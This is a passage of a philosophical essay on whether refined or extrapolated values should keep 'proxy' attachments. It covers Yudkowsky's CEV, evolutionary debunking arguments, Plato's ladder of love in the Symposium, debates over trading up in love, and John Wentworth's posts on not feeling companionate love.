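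One of his commenters, wuwei, sees no difficulty in the list, arguing that the taste for sugar is a true value and that people also value their health, which may outweigh it. Goetz finds it odd to design an AI that likes sugar. Michael Vassar replies that the AI should like us to have sugar, rather than like sugar itself. These replies amount to keeping the proxy as an end and letting other ends compete with it, as the eater did when she chose fruit over both the dessert and the paste. They work well for sugar and tolerably for the snakes, since someone can dislike snakes and still have stronger reasons not to destroy harmless ones.

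Goetz considers what the creature wants and what evolution "wants", but the case of violence needs a further criterion. CEV supplies one by also considering people's wishes about their own wants, such as Fred's. A man who enjoys hitting people may wish that he didn't, while few couples wish that they didn't enjoy sex without conceiving. We can therefore decide on principle which preferences to keep, by whether people wish to have them, and reach the answers most readers expect.

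However, Goetz's remark that admiration for peacefulness is recent is a strong reply. In the *Iliad*, Hector hopes his son will come home carrying the bloodstained spoils of a man he has killed. If Fred had grown up in Hector's Troy, he might have wished to be fiercer than he was, and the third condition would have made him so. CEV relies on further knowledge and on growing up together to bring the two Freds into agreement. This might work, but Yudkowsky offers hopes rather than evidence that it would, and he says he is not sure the procedure would find what is best in people.

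*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, published online in 2025, proposes an alternative to CEV in which AIs take "human values" to mean the evolved preferences that humans actually share, as described by evolutionary psychology. The author expects AIs to then ask whether they should respect people's love of sugar and fat, which no longer suits their surroundings, or go by the values people would have if they had evolved for today's world. The author says evolutionary psychology does not answer this, and falls back on the conditions of CEV, adding the condition that we "were more evolved".

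The extra condition is suspect because people perfectly adapted to supermarkets might not care for sweetness at all, and a person today could reasonably regard those tastes as someone else's. The proposal does limit the extrapolation to a certain distance, and it calls for the AIs to discuss the results with us. But it was meant to replace reflection with biology, and it has to bring reflection back to handle the dessert example, its first hard case.

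### Whether evolved values can be trusted

The best argument for distrusting evolved values is that natural selection shaped them, and natural selection does not track the truth about what is right or good. The argument does not assume that evolution has a purpose. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, introduce evolutionary debunking arguments like this one with an example. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but you no longer have any justification for holding it. On this argument, our values are just as unjustified.

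The philosopher Sharon Street's version of the evolutionary debunking argument covers all our values. She argues that we have no reason to think knowing moral truths would have helped our ancestors to reproduce, so values shaped by selection would be extremely unlikely to match those truths. Other versions apply only to some values. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolution undermines egoistic values but not impartial benevolence, and François Jaquet makes a similar case against favouring our own species.

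Debunking a value gives you a reason to stop relying on it, but no reason to pursue fitness instead, just as learning about the pill gives you no reason to want what its maker wanted. In its most sweeping form, the debunking argument gives you no reason to pursue anything. An engineer who accepted that form couldn't solve the problem by aligning her AI with whatever moral theory turns out to be true. As Dale and Saad point out, choosing that standard is itself a value judgement, and the argument has already undermined her value judgements. If she discarded every evolved proxy, she would have nothing left with which to choose a replacement.

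Philosophers resist the debunking argument in several ways. Some object that it proves too much, because it would also undermine many beliefs that have nothing to do with morality. Dale and Saad suggest that when an argument threatens a large part of what we believe, it may be more reasonable to reject the argument than to overhaul the beliefs, and they consider the global versions arguably the least plausible. Street herself concludes that moral facts depend on our attitudes. On such a view, evolution could not debunk morality, just as a table manner is not mistaken merely because people with a different past would have had a different one.

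Local debunking arguments are harder to dismiss, and they seem the best case so far for discarding particular proxies. Someone who learns that she ranks strangers below neighbours only because her ancestors lived in small bands might well trust the ranking less. But anyone who debunks some values this way has to explain why the same argument doesn't debunk the others. *The Gift We Give To Tomorrow* traces even Gandhi's concern for all humanity back through evolution, to empathy, a sense of fairness, a liking for simple principles and a talent for political argument. De Lazari-Radek and Singer's position requires that the reasoning in that history led to something true, which needs a separate argument.

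Debunking is also weaker against preferences that make no claim. Unlike the belief that humans matter more than pigs, a liking for sweetness or love for a particular child does not obviously assert anything that could be false. To debunk those preferences too, a critic would need something like the good-based theory of desire, along with an account of goodness that does not depend on the person.

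Under CEV, a debunking argument is one of the things people would learn about if they knew more. Some would then give up their favouritism and others would keep it, so the argument would enter the extrapolation as information, not as a rule for sorting values. But Dale and Saad warn that an AI might change its values in response to a debunking argument whether or not the argument is correct. Extrapolated people could make the same mistake, especially if they heard the argument before the replies.

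### The order of reflection

Suppose Fred hates being bored and wishes he never felt that way. In one extrapolation, he first learns what a life without boredom would be like, then decides which of his feelings he would prefer to lose. He pictures himself replaying his best afternoon forever, is appalled, and keeps his boredom. In another, he decides first, loses his boredom, and only then learns the same facts. The endless afternoon now sounds delightful to him. Both versions of Fred end up knowing the same things, and each is glad of the procedure that produced him.

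Yudkowsky says a person can start by asking which definition of wisdom he would choose if he knew more and thought faster, and continue from there. Asking first what he would count as wise if he were wiser would not work, because that question already needs a definition of wisdom. Applied to boredom, Yudkowsky's advice puts knowledge first and gives the better result. But it is only a partial remedy, because knowledge has to arrive in some order too. Critics of CEV add that even a person's mood when she hears an argument can affect which arguments she trusts later, so small accidents early in the process could produce large differences at the end.

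Yudkowsky accepts that different starting definitions may lead to different stable endpoints, and he doesn't much mind which one humanity reaches as long as it is a good place to live. That is a sensible attitude for someone whose main fear is extinction, and a person could share it while agreeing with everything the critics say about accidents. It is less reassuring to anyone who wants to know whether a particular attachment would survive, since it might be present at one good endpoint and missing from another.

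LessWrong's entry on CEV quotes a clarification from Yudkowsky that "coherent" means the AI should act only on the parts of people's extrapolated wishes that agree. It does not mean that all their wishes will agree. Where the extrapolation could settle in more than one place, the AI should keep satisfactory options open. This creates a presumption in favour of leaving proxy preferences alone. If some orders of reflection would end Ines's love of full shelves and others would not, the AI has no clear instruction to end it.

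The 2004 text contains a stronger protection, and Yudkowsky illustrates it with cheesecake. He imagines that our very distant future selves will probably attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive can follow. He thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. Advice from very far along an extrapolation should count for more when it warns against a loss than when it recommends something new. Under that rule, an AI would need much better evidence to remake people around a refined target than to preserve a proxy they might later miss. But a few pages later, Yudkowsky has second thoughts about building such rules in from the start, because they might make a flawed first design too hard to replace. Whether to adopt the rule that protects the cheesecake would then depend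 on people's extrapolated wishes.

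## Plato's ladder of love

Fred kept or lost his boredom depending on whether he learned the facts before or after choosing his feelings. In Plato's *Symposium*, a dialogue from the fourth century BC, a lover must refine his desires in a fixed sequence of stages, led by a guide. He begins with a passion for one beautiful body and ends by contemplating beauty itself. Scholars disagree about whether he still loves another person by the end.

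The dialogue takes place at a party at the playwright Agathon's house, where the guests give speeches in praise of Eros, the god of love. Socrates repeats what he claims to have learned years earlier from Diotima, a priestess who may be Plato's invention. She describes a kind of love called *erōs*, which Carone's *The Virtues of Platonic Love* explains as a desire for beauty that comes from lacking something. Sexual desire is its most basic form, but a person can also feel it for reading. Wanting to look after a friend is a different kind of love, because it need not come from a lack. Diotima's gods feel no erōs, since they lack nothing.

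### The six stages

Suppose Theo, a young Athenian, falls in love with another man, Damon. At the first stage he loves Damon's body and produces beautiful *logoi*, a Greek word for speeches, arguments and explanations. Many scholars take these to be conventional compliments. Blondell, in *Where is Socrates on the “Ladder of Love”?*, expects them to be closer to Socrates' own conversation. Theo might start with Damon's looks and go on to ask what makes a body beautiful.

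That question would help Theo reach the second stage, where he sees that the beauty of any one body is akin to the beauty of any other. Diotima says it would be very foolish not to regard the beauty of all bodies as one and the same. Theo comes to love all beautiful bodies and relaxes his violent passion for one body, which he now looks down on as a small thing (210b, in the standard page numbering of Plato's works).

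At the third stage, the lover comes to value beauty in souls above beauty in bodies. He is now content to love and care for someone who has a decent soul and only a little physical beauty, and he looks for things to say that will make young people better. He still values bodily beauty, and Blondell points out that he never pursues beautiful souls regardless of the bodies they inhabit.

To improve another person, Theo soon has to ask which ways of living are worth teaching. This leads him to the fourth stage, where he looks at the beauty of practices and laws, sees that all of it is related, and comes to think of bodily beauty as something small (210c). At the fifth stage he turns to the branches of knowledge. He can now look out over a "great sea of beauty", which inspires him to philosophy, and he is no longer a slave to the beauty of one boy, one man or one practice (210d).

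Then he suddenly sees Beauty itself, the goal of all his earlier labours. Unlike Damon, who will age and even now is beautiful only in some respects and to some people, Beauty itself never comes into being or perishes, and it is not beautiful in one way and ugly in another. Diotima tells Socrates that human life is worth living, if ever, when one contemplates Beauty itself, and that a lover who sees it will give birth to true virtue, whereas before he could produce only images of virtue.

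Diotima sums up the ascent by comparing beautiful things to steps (211c). In her summary, which leaves out souls, the lover climbs from one body to two, from two to all, and then to practices, to kinds of learning and finally to Beauty.

### Leaving or keeping the lower loves

On the exclusive reading, Theo stops loving each thing when he finds something better, and ends up loving only Beauty itself. On the inclusive reading, he still loves the earlier things, but they rank lower as he comes to love more things.

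The debate owes much to a paper by Moravcsik, *Reason and Eros in the Ascent Passage of the Symposium* (1960). In the version he published in 1972, he called the moments at 210b and 210c "disdaining steps", because the lover seems to spurn what he loved before. Hooper, in *Scaling the Ladder*, thinks the disdain comes largely from the translators. A widely used English translation has the lover "despise" his passion for one body and think bodily beauty "a thing of no importance". But the Greek adjective in both places is *smikron*, "small", and the participle translated as "despise" can also mean "think slightly of". Hooper argues that it would be odd to despise something for having a small value. He admits that most translators prefer the stronger sense.

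His argument is convincing for the lower stages. Plato's image of the great sea of beauty supports it, since Theo could hardly look out over all these beautiful things if he had stopped seeing beauty in most of them. Blondell compares him to someone looking at a landscape through an infrared sensor, who can see how warm each thing really is. Damon is as beautiful as he ever was, but his beauty is tiny compared with the beauty of understanding.

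The last step is much harder to reconcile with the inclusive reading. *Moral Transformation and the Love of Beauty in Plato's Symposium* (Obdrzalek 2010) collects the evidence against that reading. Diotima says that whoever has seen Beauty will not measure it against gold, clothes or beautiful boys, and Obdrzalek doubts that a man who still loved someone would class that person with clothes. Diotima also praises Beauty for being free of human flesh, colours and other "mortal nonsense". Earlier in her speech, two lovers bring up their spiritual offspring together (209c), but at the top of the ladder the lover rears his virtue alone.

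The comparison with steps doesn't clearly support discarding earlier loves, because climbers leave each step behind but don't usually destroy the staircase. If Theo values Damon only as a step, he has demoted him to a means. This differs from discarding him, because Theo would have a reason to keep Damon for as long as he might need to climb again. Blondell thinks he would need to, since no human being can stay at the top for good and there is no sign that anyone may skip a step on the way back up.

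Hooper tries to make even the last step inclusive by distinguishing the object of a desire from its ground. The object is the thing Theo wants, and the ground is the reason he wants it. At first Theo supposes that bodies, souls and laws each have their own kind of beauty. On Hooper's account, he discovers at the top that a single beauty has been the ground of all his loves. This beauty is not a new rival to Damon, so Theo has no reason to turn away from him.

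This would settle the matter if Diotima described Beauty as a feature that beautiful things share. She does say that they share in it, but also that it exists by itself, and not in any animal, the earth or the sky. Hooper replies that she speaks of it as if it were an object because abstract theory would have spoiled the poetry of her speech and been too hard for the guests to follow. That may be so, but if readers can explain away awkward lines as concessions to her audience, they can make the passage fit almost any view.

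Carone accepts that Theo reaches something beyond persons but argues that he returns to them, because the virtue he gives birth to includes justice and moderation, which he can practise only among other people. She compares him to the prisoner in Plato's *Republic* who escapes from a cave, sees the real world and returns to the others. Socrates, after all, ends the speech by saying that he tries to persuade other people of what Diotima taught him. Carone adds that lovers who share spiritual offspring have a firmer friendship than parents do. However, Diotima says this before the ascent begins, about lovers whom Obdrzalek believes she is quietly criticising. Carone thinks the burden of proof lies with anyone who claims that one part of the speech cancels another.

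According to Hooper, exclusive readings were more common in the last quarter of the twentieth century, and more recent scholars have tended to prefer inclusive ones. Moravcsik had moved from an exclusive reading to an inclusive one by 2000. Martha Nussbaum reads the ascent exclusively, and Obdrzalek sides with her and with Gregory Vlastos, who complained that Plato has us love people's qualities and not the people. But Blondell calls her own view of the great sea weakly inclusive and likens it to one that Vlastos took in 1991, so Vlastos doesn't belong wholly to either side.

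Anthony Price and Christopher Rowe think the beloved stays with the lover all the way up the ladder. Terence Irwin holds that a lover at the top can still respond to beautiful young men, and that this response may even express his being there. *Platonic Love for Persons* lists Alexander Nehamas with Price among those who have tried to show that loving particular individuals is consistent with the philosopher's pursuit of beauty, or important to it. At the last step, Blondell sides with the exclusive readers, who think the lover leaves the earlier objects of his love behind, because she argues that he cannot give his full attention to bodies, souls, practices and Beauty itself at once.

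### Mistaken love and partial love

Whether Theo should keep loving Damon as he climbs the ladder depends a good deal on whether the ascent corrects a mistake or completes a partial view. If he was wrong to see beauty in Damon, he has a reason to stop loving him. If the beauty he saw was real but only a small part of what there is, he has a reason to love more things, but so far no reason to stop loving Damon.

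Obdrzalek finds a serious mistake in ordinary love. Diotima explains, before describing the ascent, that most lovers want to possess good things for ever, and so want to be immortal. They pursue this through children or lasting fame. Diotima claims that Alcestis would not have offered to die in her husband's place unless she expected people to remember her virtue for ever. Beauty stimulates these lovers to reproduce in one way or another. Obdrzalek points out that the plan cannot work, because a dead man possesses nothing, even if his children flourish. She also thinks these lovers have confused the good with themselves.

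On Obdrzalek's interpretation, ordinary lovers treat beauty as a means when they should value it for its own sake, and the ascent corrects this. Their mistake is the reverse of the usual story about proxies, in which people come to value a mere means as an end. Ordinary lovers also want to own beauty, but no one can own Beauty itself, and the lover at the top of the ladder is content to contemplate it.

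To explain why both conditions count as love, she borrows Railton's distinction about happiness. Someone who thinks only of becoming happy will miss the friendships that would have made them happy, and may do better by caring about other things. Similarly, all lovers want to be complete, but those who pursue completeness directly think about themselves. A lover absorbed in Beauty instead forgets what he lacks and comes as close to completeness as a human being can.

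Theo need not have been mistaken about Damon. Obdrzalek takes the early stages of the ascent to be ordinary love done correctly, so Theo already loves beauty when he loves one body. On her reading, he loses interest in Damon because he becomes absorbed in something incomparably better. Like the woman who loved her home town, he has learned nothing bad about the person he stops loving.

Hooper explains in more detail what moves Theo upwards. At each stage Theo tries to explain why he finds something beautiful, and his explanation either covers more than he intended or leaves something out. His explanation of why Damon's body is beautiful may also apply to other bodies, which shows him that they are akin. His explanation of what is beautiful in souls may not cover good laws, which leads him to consider another kind of beauty. Theo's errors are in his theories and give him no reason to think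 that he loved the wrong man.

Carone allows for both error and incompleteness. In her example, Tom loves Mary, who gossips maliciously but is kind to the poor. If Tom loves her for her kindness, he loves something that really is beautiful. If he loves the gossip, it can only be because he wrongly finds it beautiful, and he would stop if he knew better. Better knowledge would therefore remove his love of the gossip and keep his love of her kindness, because only the kindness is beautiful, whereas Brandt's procedure removed whatever happened to wear away.

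This only works if there is a fact about what is beautiful, an assumption Carone acknowledges is controversial. On her account, the target of love is a good that exists whether or not Tom recognises it. Someone who thinks beauty depends on the beholder would have no grounds for correcting Tom, or for saying that Theo is closer to the truth at the top of the ladder than at the bottom.

### Socrates and Alcibiades

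After Socrates finishes, the politician Alcibiades arrives drunk and gives a speech praising him. He describes a man who ignores cold and hunger, who once stood all night in thought while on campaign, and who is constantly falling for beautiful people. Alcibiades once offered his good looks in exchange for Socrates' wisdom, and Socrates refused, saying he would be trading gold for bronze. Alcibiades concludes that Socrates' attraction to beautiful people is a pretence and that he cares nothing for physical beauty.

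Nussbaum sees Alcibiades' speech as a challenge to Diotima's. In her view, Alcibiades loves one particular man and understands something about love that general theory misses. She thinks Plato makes readers choose between the two, because "one sort of understanding blocks the other". Carone thinks Alcibiades shows what happens to people who don't reflect on love. He has mistaken Socrates for Beauty itself, and expects from him what no human being can supply.

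Carone's interpretation is hard to accept in full, because Alcibiades can be confused about philosophy and still be right that Socrates matters to him as nobody else does. But she notices that Socrates tells Agathon his love for Alcibiades is "no trivial matter", which counts against the exclusive reading. On that reading, if Socrates has finished the ascent, he should find such a love trivial. Obdrzalek concedes that Socrates may be the strongest evidence against her, but answers that he keeps his distance even in company and falls into trances when he could be talking to his friends.

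Socrates may not have finished the ascent. Diotima doubted that he could, and he claims only to be convinced by what she said, not to know it. Blondell finds evidence in the dialogues for placing him on every step, including some that he should have left long ago. For example, he prefers souls to bodies but still seeks out the most handsome men in Athens. She largely agrees with Steve Lowenstam, who suggests that Socrates moves up and down. On this view, he can love Alcibiades at dinner and nobody while he stands in a neighbour's doorway, lost in thought. She adds that Socrates, Plato's best example of a philosophical lover, never seems to climb in the orderly way Diotima requires.

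### What Theo has to give up

Theo's love for Damon has three parts he could lose separately: his belief that Damon's beauty is unique, the violence of his passion, and his attachment to Damon himself.

The belief is discarded on both readings, because Diotima calls it great foolishness. But Theo can still think Damon is more beautiful than others. Hooper observes that two bodies can share the same beauty while one shows it more fully.

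Both readings also require the passion for one body to weaken, because Diotima says it must at 210b. On the exclusive reading, its full force passes to Beauty itself. An inclusive reader can let Theo keep more of that passion, and might cite Socrates as an example. In Blondell's view, Socrates behaves like someone who loves many beautiful people as intensely as a lover of one.

Only the exclusive reading requires Theo to give up Damon. The line at 210b is poor evidence that he does, even if "despise" is the right translation. There he looks down on his passion for a single body, and he goes on to love all beautiful bodies, presumably still including Damon's. He begins to care for someone as a person only at the next stage, where the Greek verb is one that people often used for concern about their families. The exclusive reader has to rely on Diotima's later remarks about slavery to one person's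 beauty, gold and clothes, and the lover alone with Beauty. Those remarks are good evidence that Damon hardly matters to Theo while Theo is contemplating Beauty, but much weaker evidence of how Theo feels about him at other times.

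## Love for one person and whether it survives refinement

On Plato's ladder, Theo's love moves from Damon to Beauty itself. The same difficulty arises when the alternative is another person. Suppose Theo loves Damon because Damon is handsome, witty and kind, and then he meets Nikos, who is handsomer, wittier and kinder. If those qualities are Theo's reason for loving Damon, he seems to have a better reason to love Nikos. But people in love don't usually leave for someone with more of the qualities they value, and if Theo did so at the first opportunity, we would wonder whether he had ever been in love.

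Bovens (2021), in *Love*, shows how unusual this is by comparing love with a taste for chocolate. Someone raves about one brand's velvety texture, bitterness and hazelnut smell. Bovens offers her a Belgian praline that has more of all three, and she switches. She might also switch after reading the ingredients, or after the maker changed its cocoa supplier. Nobody would conclude that she had never really liked the old brand. We expect love to be steadier when a rival appears, when unwelcome facts come out and when the beloved changes. Bovens calls this the constancy of love.

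Extrapolation would deliberately put love through two of these trials, because it gives a person more facts and more options to compare. This is a good way to improve her taste in chocolate, but if love should withstand both trials, a procedure that ended Theo's love by introducing him to Nikos may have spoiled that love instead of refining it.

Bovens accepts that constancy has limits. It would be heartless to tell a woman who leaves an abusive husband that she never loved him, and devotion to a worn-out, polluting car is misplaced constancy. He also discusses the war reporter Janine di Giovanni, who divorced after her husband gave up drinking. She wrote that she had loved him partly for the rage and drive that went with the drink. By most people's standards her husband had improved, so anyone who ranked his qualities would have expected her to love him more.

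### What takes over from the qualities

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Love* (2005) separates two worries about loving people for their qualities. The first is Vlastos's objection to Plato that if we love people only insofar as they embody beauty or virtue, we appreciate their excellences but feel no disinterested affection for them. The second is that the person we love would be fungible, meaning that someone relevantly similar could replace them without loss, as two five-dollar bills can replace a ten.

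Jennifer Whiting and Neil Delaney answer Vlastos fairly well. Whiting rejects the choice he offers, because Damon's excellences make him who he is, so valuing them for their own sake already means being committed to him. Delaney separates the object of love (Damon) from its grounds (his qualities), much as Hooper did for Beauty. But Nikos has more of the same qualities, so neither answer yet explains why Theo should stay with Damon.

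It isn't obvious which of Theo's preferences is the proxy. If his target is wit and kindness, the proxy is his attachment to Damon, which he formed because he found those qualities in him. Refinement would then lead him to leave Damon for Nikos. But if his target is Damon himself, the proxy is his liking for wit, which drew his attention to someone he could love and which he may no longer need. Most philosophers who reject trading up take Damon to be the target, but they disagree about what gives Theo a reason to stay once Damon's qualities no longer do.

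Robert Nozick answers that lovers share an identity. They want to form a "we", in which they pool their well-being and some of their decisions. For example, one of them might leave an interesting article for the other, who would enjoy it more, because only one of them needs to have read it. If Theo thinks of himself this way, leaving Damon would destroy part of himself. Damon's looks and wit helped create the "we", but they could fade without removing Theo's reason to stay. Neera Badhwar objects that Theo could then never leave, whoever Damon became, which she says would be addiction rather than love.

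A defender of Nozick could treat the loss of the shared self as a loss to weigh against leaving, instead of a bar to it. Suppose Theo values Damon's qualities at 6 and Nikos's at 8, and the shared self adds b to Damon's score. Theo stays as long as b is greater than 2, and he can leave if Damon becomes cruel and Damon's score collapses. But a rival worth 20 would still win unless b were above 14, so a large b makes Damon harder to replace without making him irreplaceable. The value of b also needs a defence, as the weight on sweetness did.

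Velleman, who criticised Brandt's instruction to picture the facts vividly, gives a different reason why Damon is irreplaceable. In a 1999 article, he borrows Kant's distinction between price and dignity. We can compare things that have a price and exchange them without loss, but people have dignity, which makes such comparisons meaningless. Respect is the required response to everyone's dignity, and love is an optional further response, in which we drop our emotional defences against someone. On this view, Theo dropped his defences against Damon because Damon's way of expressing himself happens to suit Theo's sensibilities. Damon's wit helped Theo to see him as a person, so how it compares with Nikos's wit is irrelevant to Theo's love.

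Velleman keeps the qualities as evidence, in the terms used for sweetness, but they are evidence of a dignity that is the same in everybody. If refinement meant seeing that dignity more clearly, a perfectly perceptive Theo would see as much of it in Nikos, and in the man who sells them fish, as he sees in Damon. Because Velleman treats love as optional, he doesn't require Theo to love them all, but he also cannot give Theo a reason to go on loving Damon in particular. Delaney remarks that people want their lovers to go on loving them even if they become schmucks, and also want lovers who would never love a schmuck. Velleman's account satisfies only the first wish.

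Whiting and Delaney think that shared history, as well as a person's qualities, can justify love. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Whiting thinks Damon's excellences justify loving him, although many other people have excellences that would equally justify loving them. Nothing justified Theo in choosing Damon over those people, but once the two have a history of caring for each other, that history justifies Theo in continuing. An extrapolation based on this view would keep Theo's delight in Damon's wit and also give weight to their years together, which Nikos cannot match by being wittier.

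The encyclopedia's objection to this, which it credits partly to David Brink, is that having loved someone doesn't by itself seem to justify loving him now. If Damon goes through a bad time and loses the virtues that attracted Theo, most of us think Theo should stay, but "I used to love him" is a weak reason. A more specific history might provide a stronger one. If Damon once nursed Theo through a fever, Theo owes him something that he doesn't owe Nikos, but he could meet that obligation without loving Damon.

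Niko Kolodny argues that the relationship itself is the reason for love. Theo and Damon's relationship began because of Damon's looks and wit, but Theo needn't mention them to justify his love today, any more than a daughter has to mention her father's jokes to justify hers. Smuts, in *Is It Better to Love Better Things?*, replies that accounts of this kind face the same problem, since Theo should then leave Damon whenever someone promises him a better relationship. That seems too quick, because Theo has a relationship with Damon to be loyal to and doesn't yet have one with Nikos. But Kolodny still needs some way of telling which relationships are worth valuing, since Di Giovanni had a relationship with her husband too, and so does a woman whose husband beats her.

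Irving Singer and Harry Frankfurt argue instead that love makes the beloved valuable to the lover. For Singer, the lover bestows value on the beloved, whatever the beloved was worth beforehand. Theo still has to appraise Damon's strengths and weaknesses, but only to know how to look after him. Frankfurt describes love as a matter of the will, meaning the stable motives that guide and limit what a person does. Damon is valuable to Theo because Theo loves him. Damon's wit helped to cause that love without justifying it, and Theo may now treasure the wit because it is Damon's. On this view, learning more about Nikos wouldn't correct Theo's love, which never rested on the belief that Damon was the best man available. As with the evolved drives, the love's origin doesn't show it to be a mistake.

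This answer protects Theo's attachment more firmly than the others do, but it protects bad attachments just as firmly. According to the encyclopedia, it leaves no room for discernment, because if nothing justifies love, nobody can love for better or worse reasons.

Troy Jollimore tries to combine appraisal and bestowal. In his account, a lover pays close, generous attention to the beloved's good qualities, and this attention "silences" similar qualities in other people. Theo can see that Nikos is witty, but Nikos's wit doesn't strike him as a reason to do anything. Jollimore denies that this is a distortion, because he thinks there is no impartial point of view from which to see what people are worth.

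If he is right, Railton's kind of adviser is a poor judge of love. Theo-Plus knows everything about every possible partner equally vividly, so he cannot give Damon the special attention that Theo's love consists of. When he says that Nikos looks better to him, this may only mean that he isn't in love. He would have to advise Theo as a tactful friend might, by asking what the love is like for Theo.

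### Whether to love better people

Smuts favours the view that no reasons justify love, and he takes the problem of trading up as evidence for it. By love he means an attitude that includes caring about someone for her own sake. He argues that a good reason for such an attitude justifies it only if the person has the attitude because of that reason. He imagines someone who smashes a stranger's skull for wearing an ugly shirt, and the stranger turns out to be a terrorist about to set off a bomb. There was an excellent reason to strike the stranger, but the attacker didn't act on it and so deserves no credit for the lucky result.

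Smuts uses this requirement against Frankfurt, who thinks our main reason to love is that loving is good for us. Smuts agrees that it probably is, since it may save us from boredom and apathy, but argues that Theo cannot care about Damon for Damon's own sake in order to be less bored. Frankfurt acknowledges the apparent conflict and answers that only a genuinely selfless lover gets the benefit. Smuts replies that this makes the benefit another happy accident.

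Smuts's argument is a problem for any extrapolation that tries to reduce love to a means. Ines can knowingly keep thirty days' food for the sake of her sleep, but Theo cannot love Damon for the sake of his own sleep. An adviser might want Theo to stay in love because it does him good, but Theo himself has to treat love as an end, because he could not adopt the adviser's reason and still love Damon in Smuts's sense.

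It still seems better to love some people than others. Susan Wolf suggests that we should consider the worth of the beloved, our affinity with them and the value of the relationship as a means to other things. Smuts thinks these criteria work for kinds of music but not for people, because an athletic father would have to love his sporty child more than an equally worthy child who hated games.

Smuts's test case is Evita, who meets an oddly attractive stranger in Argentina in 1950. She discovers that he is Adolf Hitler, who faked his death, and falls in love with him anyway. Something has gone badly wrong, but Smuts doesn't think this shows that there are reasons against loving some people. He argues that moral disgust normally stops love from developing, so Evita is probably indifferent to what Hitler did, and that indifference is monstrous. If she felt all the disgust she should and still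 loved him, Smuts would call her very abnormal, but he can find no further mistake in her love.

This explains the pattern of constancy well. Nikos's superior wit doesn't make Damon disgusting, so learning about it doesn't affect Theo's love. Learning that Damon had betrayed his friends to their enemies might end it. On Smuts's view, information can end love without showing that it was mistaken. The drawback is that the outcome then depends on how Theo's disgust happens to work, just as Brandt's procedure depended on which desires happened to wear away. Someone who wants extrapolation to remove Evita's love would have to show that disgust ought to block love, and Smuts says he sees no reason to think so.

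### Wentworth's button

If no reason requires Theo to love Damon, someone who has never felt love may not be making a mistake. The researcher John Wentworth discusses his own case in two posts of November 2025. In *How I Learned That I Don’t Feel Companionate Love* he reports that he lacks the warm, steady attachment that most people feel towards partners and close friends. Many readers assumed that he would choose to feel it if he could, and he answers them in *But You’d Like To Feel Companionate Love, Right? … Right?*

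Wentworth believes that his receptors for oxytocin, a hormone often associated with bonding, probably don't work. He says he would regard a button that made them normal much as he regards a syringe of heroin. It might be interesting to try, but heroin often gives people a big new goal to the detriment of their old values, and he thinks love does the same. He had wondered why some of his friends seemed happy when they worried about supporting girlfriends who had almost no income and put up with a lot of other unpleasantness. He thought these were bad relationships, and he doesn't want to become someone who feels good about them.

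Wentworth's argument about values doesn't depend on the hormone. He judges a proposed change to his values by the values he has now. If the change would make him content with things he now considers terrible, his future contentment doesn't count in its favour. He doesn't tell other people to give up love. He says losing it is very different from never having had it, and he generally likes to see people pursue their own values. His rule would therefore let Theo keep his love for Damon and let Wentworth stay as he is.

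This is a fairly strong defence of existing attachments because it doesn't depend on where they came from or whether everyone shares them. It also gives a counterexample to the idea that all reflective people would want love. One man's report is thin evidence about people in general, but one exception is enough to refute a claim about everyone. As with galaxy Joe, the weakness is that Wentworth cannot rule out that he is like the child who rejects what she would later love.

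His claims about oxytocin are much shakier, and he calls the costs that matter most to him speculative. He supposes that oxytocin is typically the strongest single contributor to a person's values, and that most people can satisfy it fairly easily, which leaves them less reason to attempt difficult things like building a company or advancing a field of research. Replying to comments on the first post, he adds that it is the main emotional motive for having children, which he says takes over people's lives for a decade or more.

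Several commenters disagree. One doubts that oxytocin has much to do with deciding to have children, as opposed to becoming attached to them afterwards. The father of a nine-month-old says he has had to make some compromises but cares about his other goals as much as before. In the comments on the second post, a reader who has felt companionate love calls it mild and pleasant, nothing like the stories people tell about heroin. The same reader suggests that Wentworth notices the couples whose relationships work badly because the others don't attract his attention. Like most of Wentworth's evidence, these comments are anecdotal.

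Animal research is another reason for caution about the hormone. Prairie voles are among the few mammals that form lasting pairs, and researchers long assumed that they needed oxytocin to do so. UCSF's *Fresh Questions About Oxytocin as the ‘Love Hormone’ Behind Pair Bonding* (2023) describes an experiment in which voles without oxytocin receptors still bonded. These voles also attacked strangers of the opposite sex, nursed their young and shared in their care, according to Stanford Medicine's *Looking for love in all the wrong hormones* (2023). The result may not apply to people, but it makes it less certain that faulty receptors explain the feeling Wentworth lacks, or that repairing them would produce it.

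He could answer by redesigning the button to give him love by whatever means worked. The comparison with heroin would still fail unless he also assumed that love would crowd out his other values. A person can reasonably refuse a change that would wreck what he cares about, but it is harder to refuse a warm feeling on those grounds if it only takes up an hour of the evening.

One commenter questions the comparison more directly by imagining a pill that makes people enjoy exercise. A man who dislikes exercise refuses the pill because athletes injure themselves, and some exercise all day and neglect everything else. The commenter agrees that nobody should want that, but says a sensible person would take the pill because exercise also makes people healthier and more energetic. In the commenter's view, Wentworth similarly describes the worst of the people who exploit the feeling of love, without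 considering the value that the feeling may point towards.

This is the best reply in either discussion. It treats the feeling as a proxy, which Wentworth has judged by cases where it failed to track its target. The man in the example presumably already wants to be healthy, so the pill serves an end he has. For the argument to work against Wentworth, the commenter still has to say what the feeling's target is and why Wentworth should want it.

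Another commenter similarly suggests to Wentworth that two people form alliances more easily if each knows that the other feels love, because each can then expect the other to overlook faults and look out for them. Wentworth might therefore take a temporary dose to help him achieve other things. That would reduce love to a means, which raises the difficulty that Smuts found. A partner who learned that he had taken the dose to secure an alliance would probably trust him less.

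The target could instead be close companionship, valued for itself. The comparison with exercise then shows that Wentworth should picture a good marriage as well as a bad one before he decides, which is useful advice. It doesn't show that he would be wrong to refuse, because that would require companionship to be good for him whether or not he wants it, as beauty was in Carone's account of Tom and Mary.

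One of the later comments compares Wentworth's position to being offered a magic pill and told only that other people were glad they took it. You could sensibly decline out of caution, but you couldn't say that the pill was against your values, because you wouldn't know what it does. Wentworth knows a lot about the downsides from a relationship that lasted about ten years, but he doesn't know what the feeling is like. Rosati's adviser had the same problem when imagining experiences. Wentworth would have to press the button to find out, and he would then judge the feeling with values that the button might have changed.

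He might learn something from a trial if the feeling arrived without disturbing the rest of him. The reader who called it mild expects this, and compares it to clearing a blocked nose and finding that food tastes good. The same reader argues that an adult who gained the feeling would not become the person he would have been with it from birth.

### What a friendship is made of

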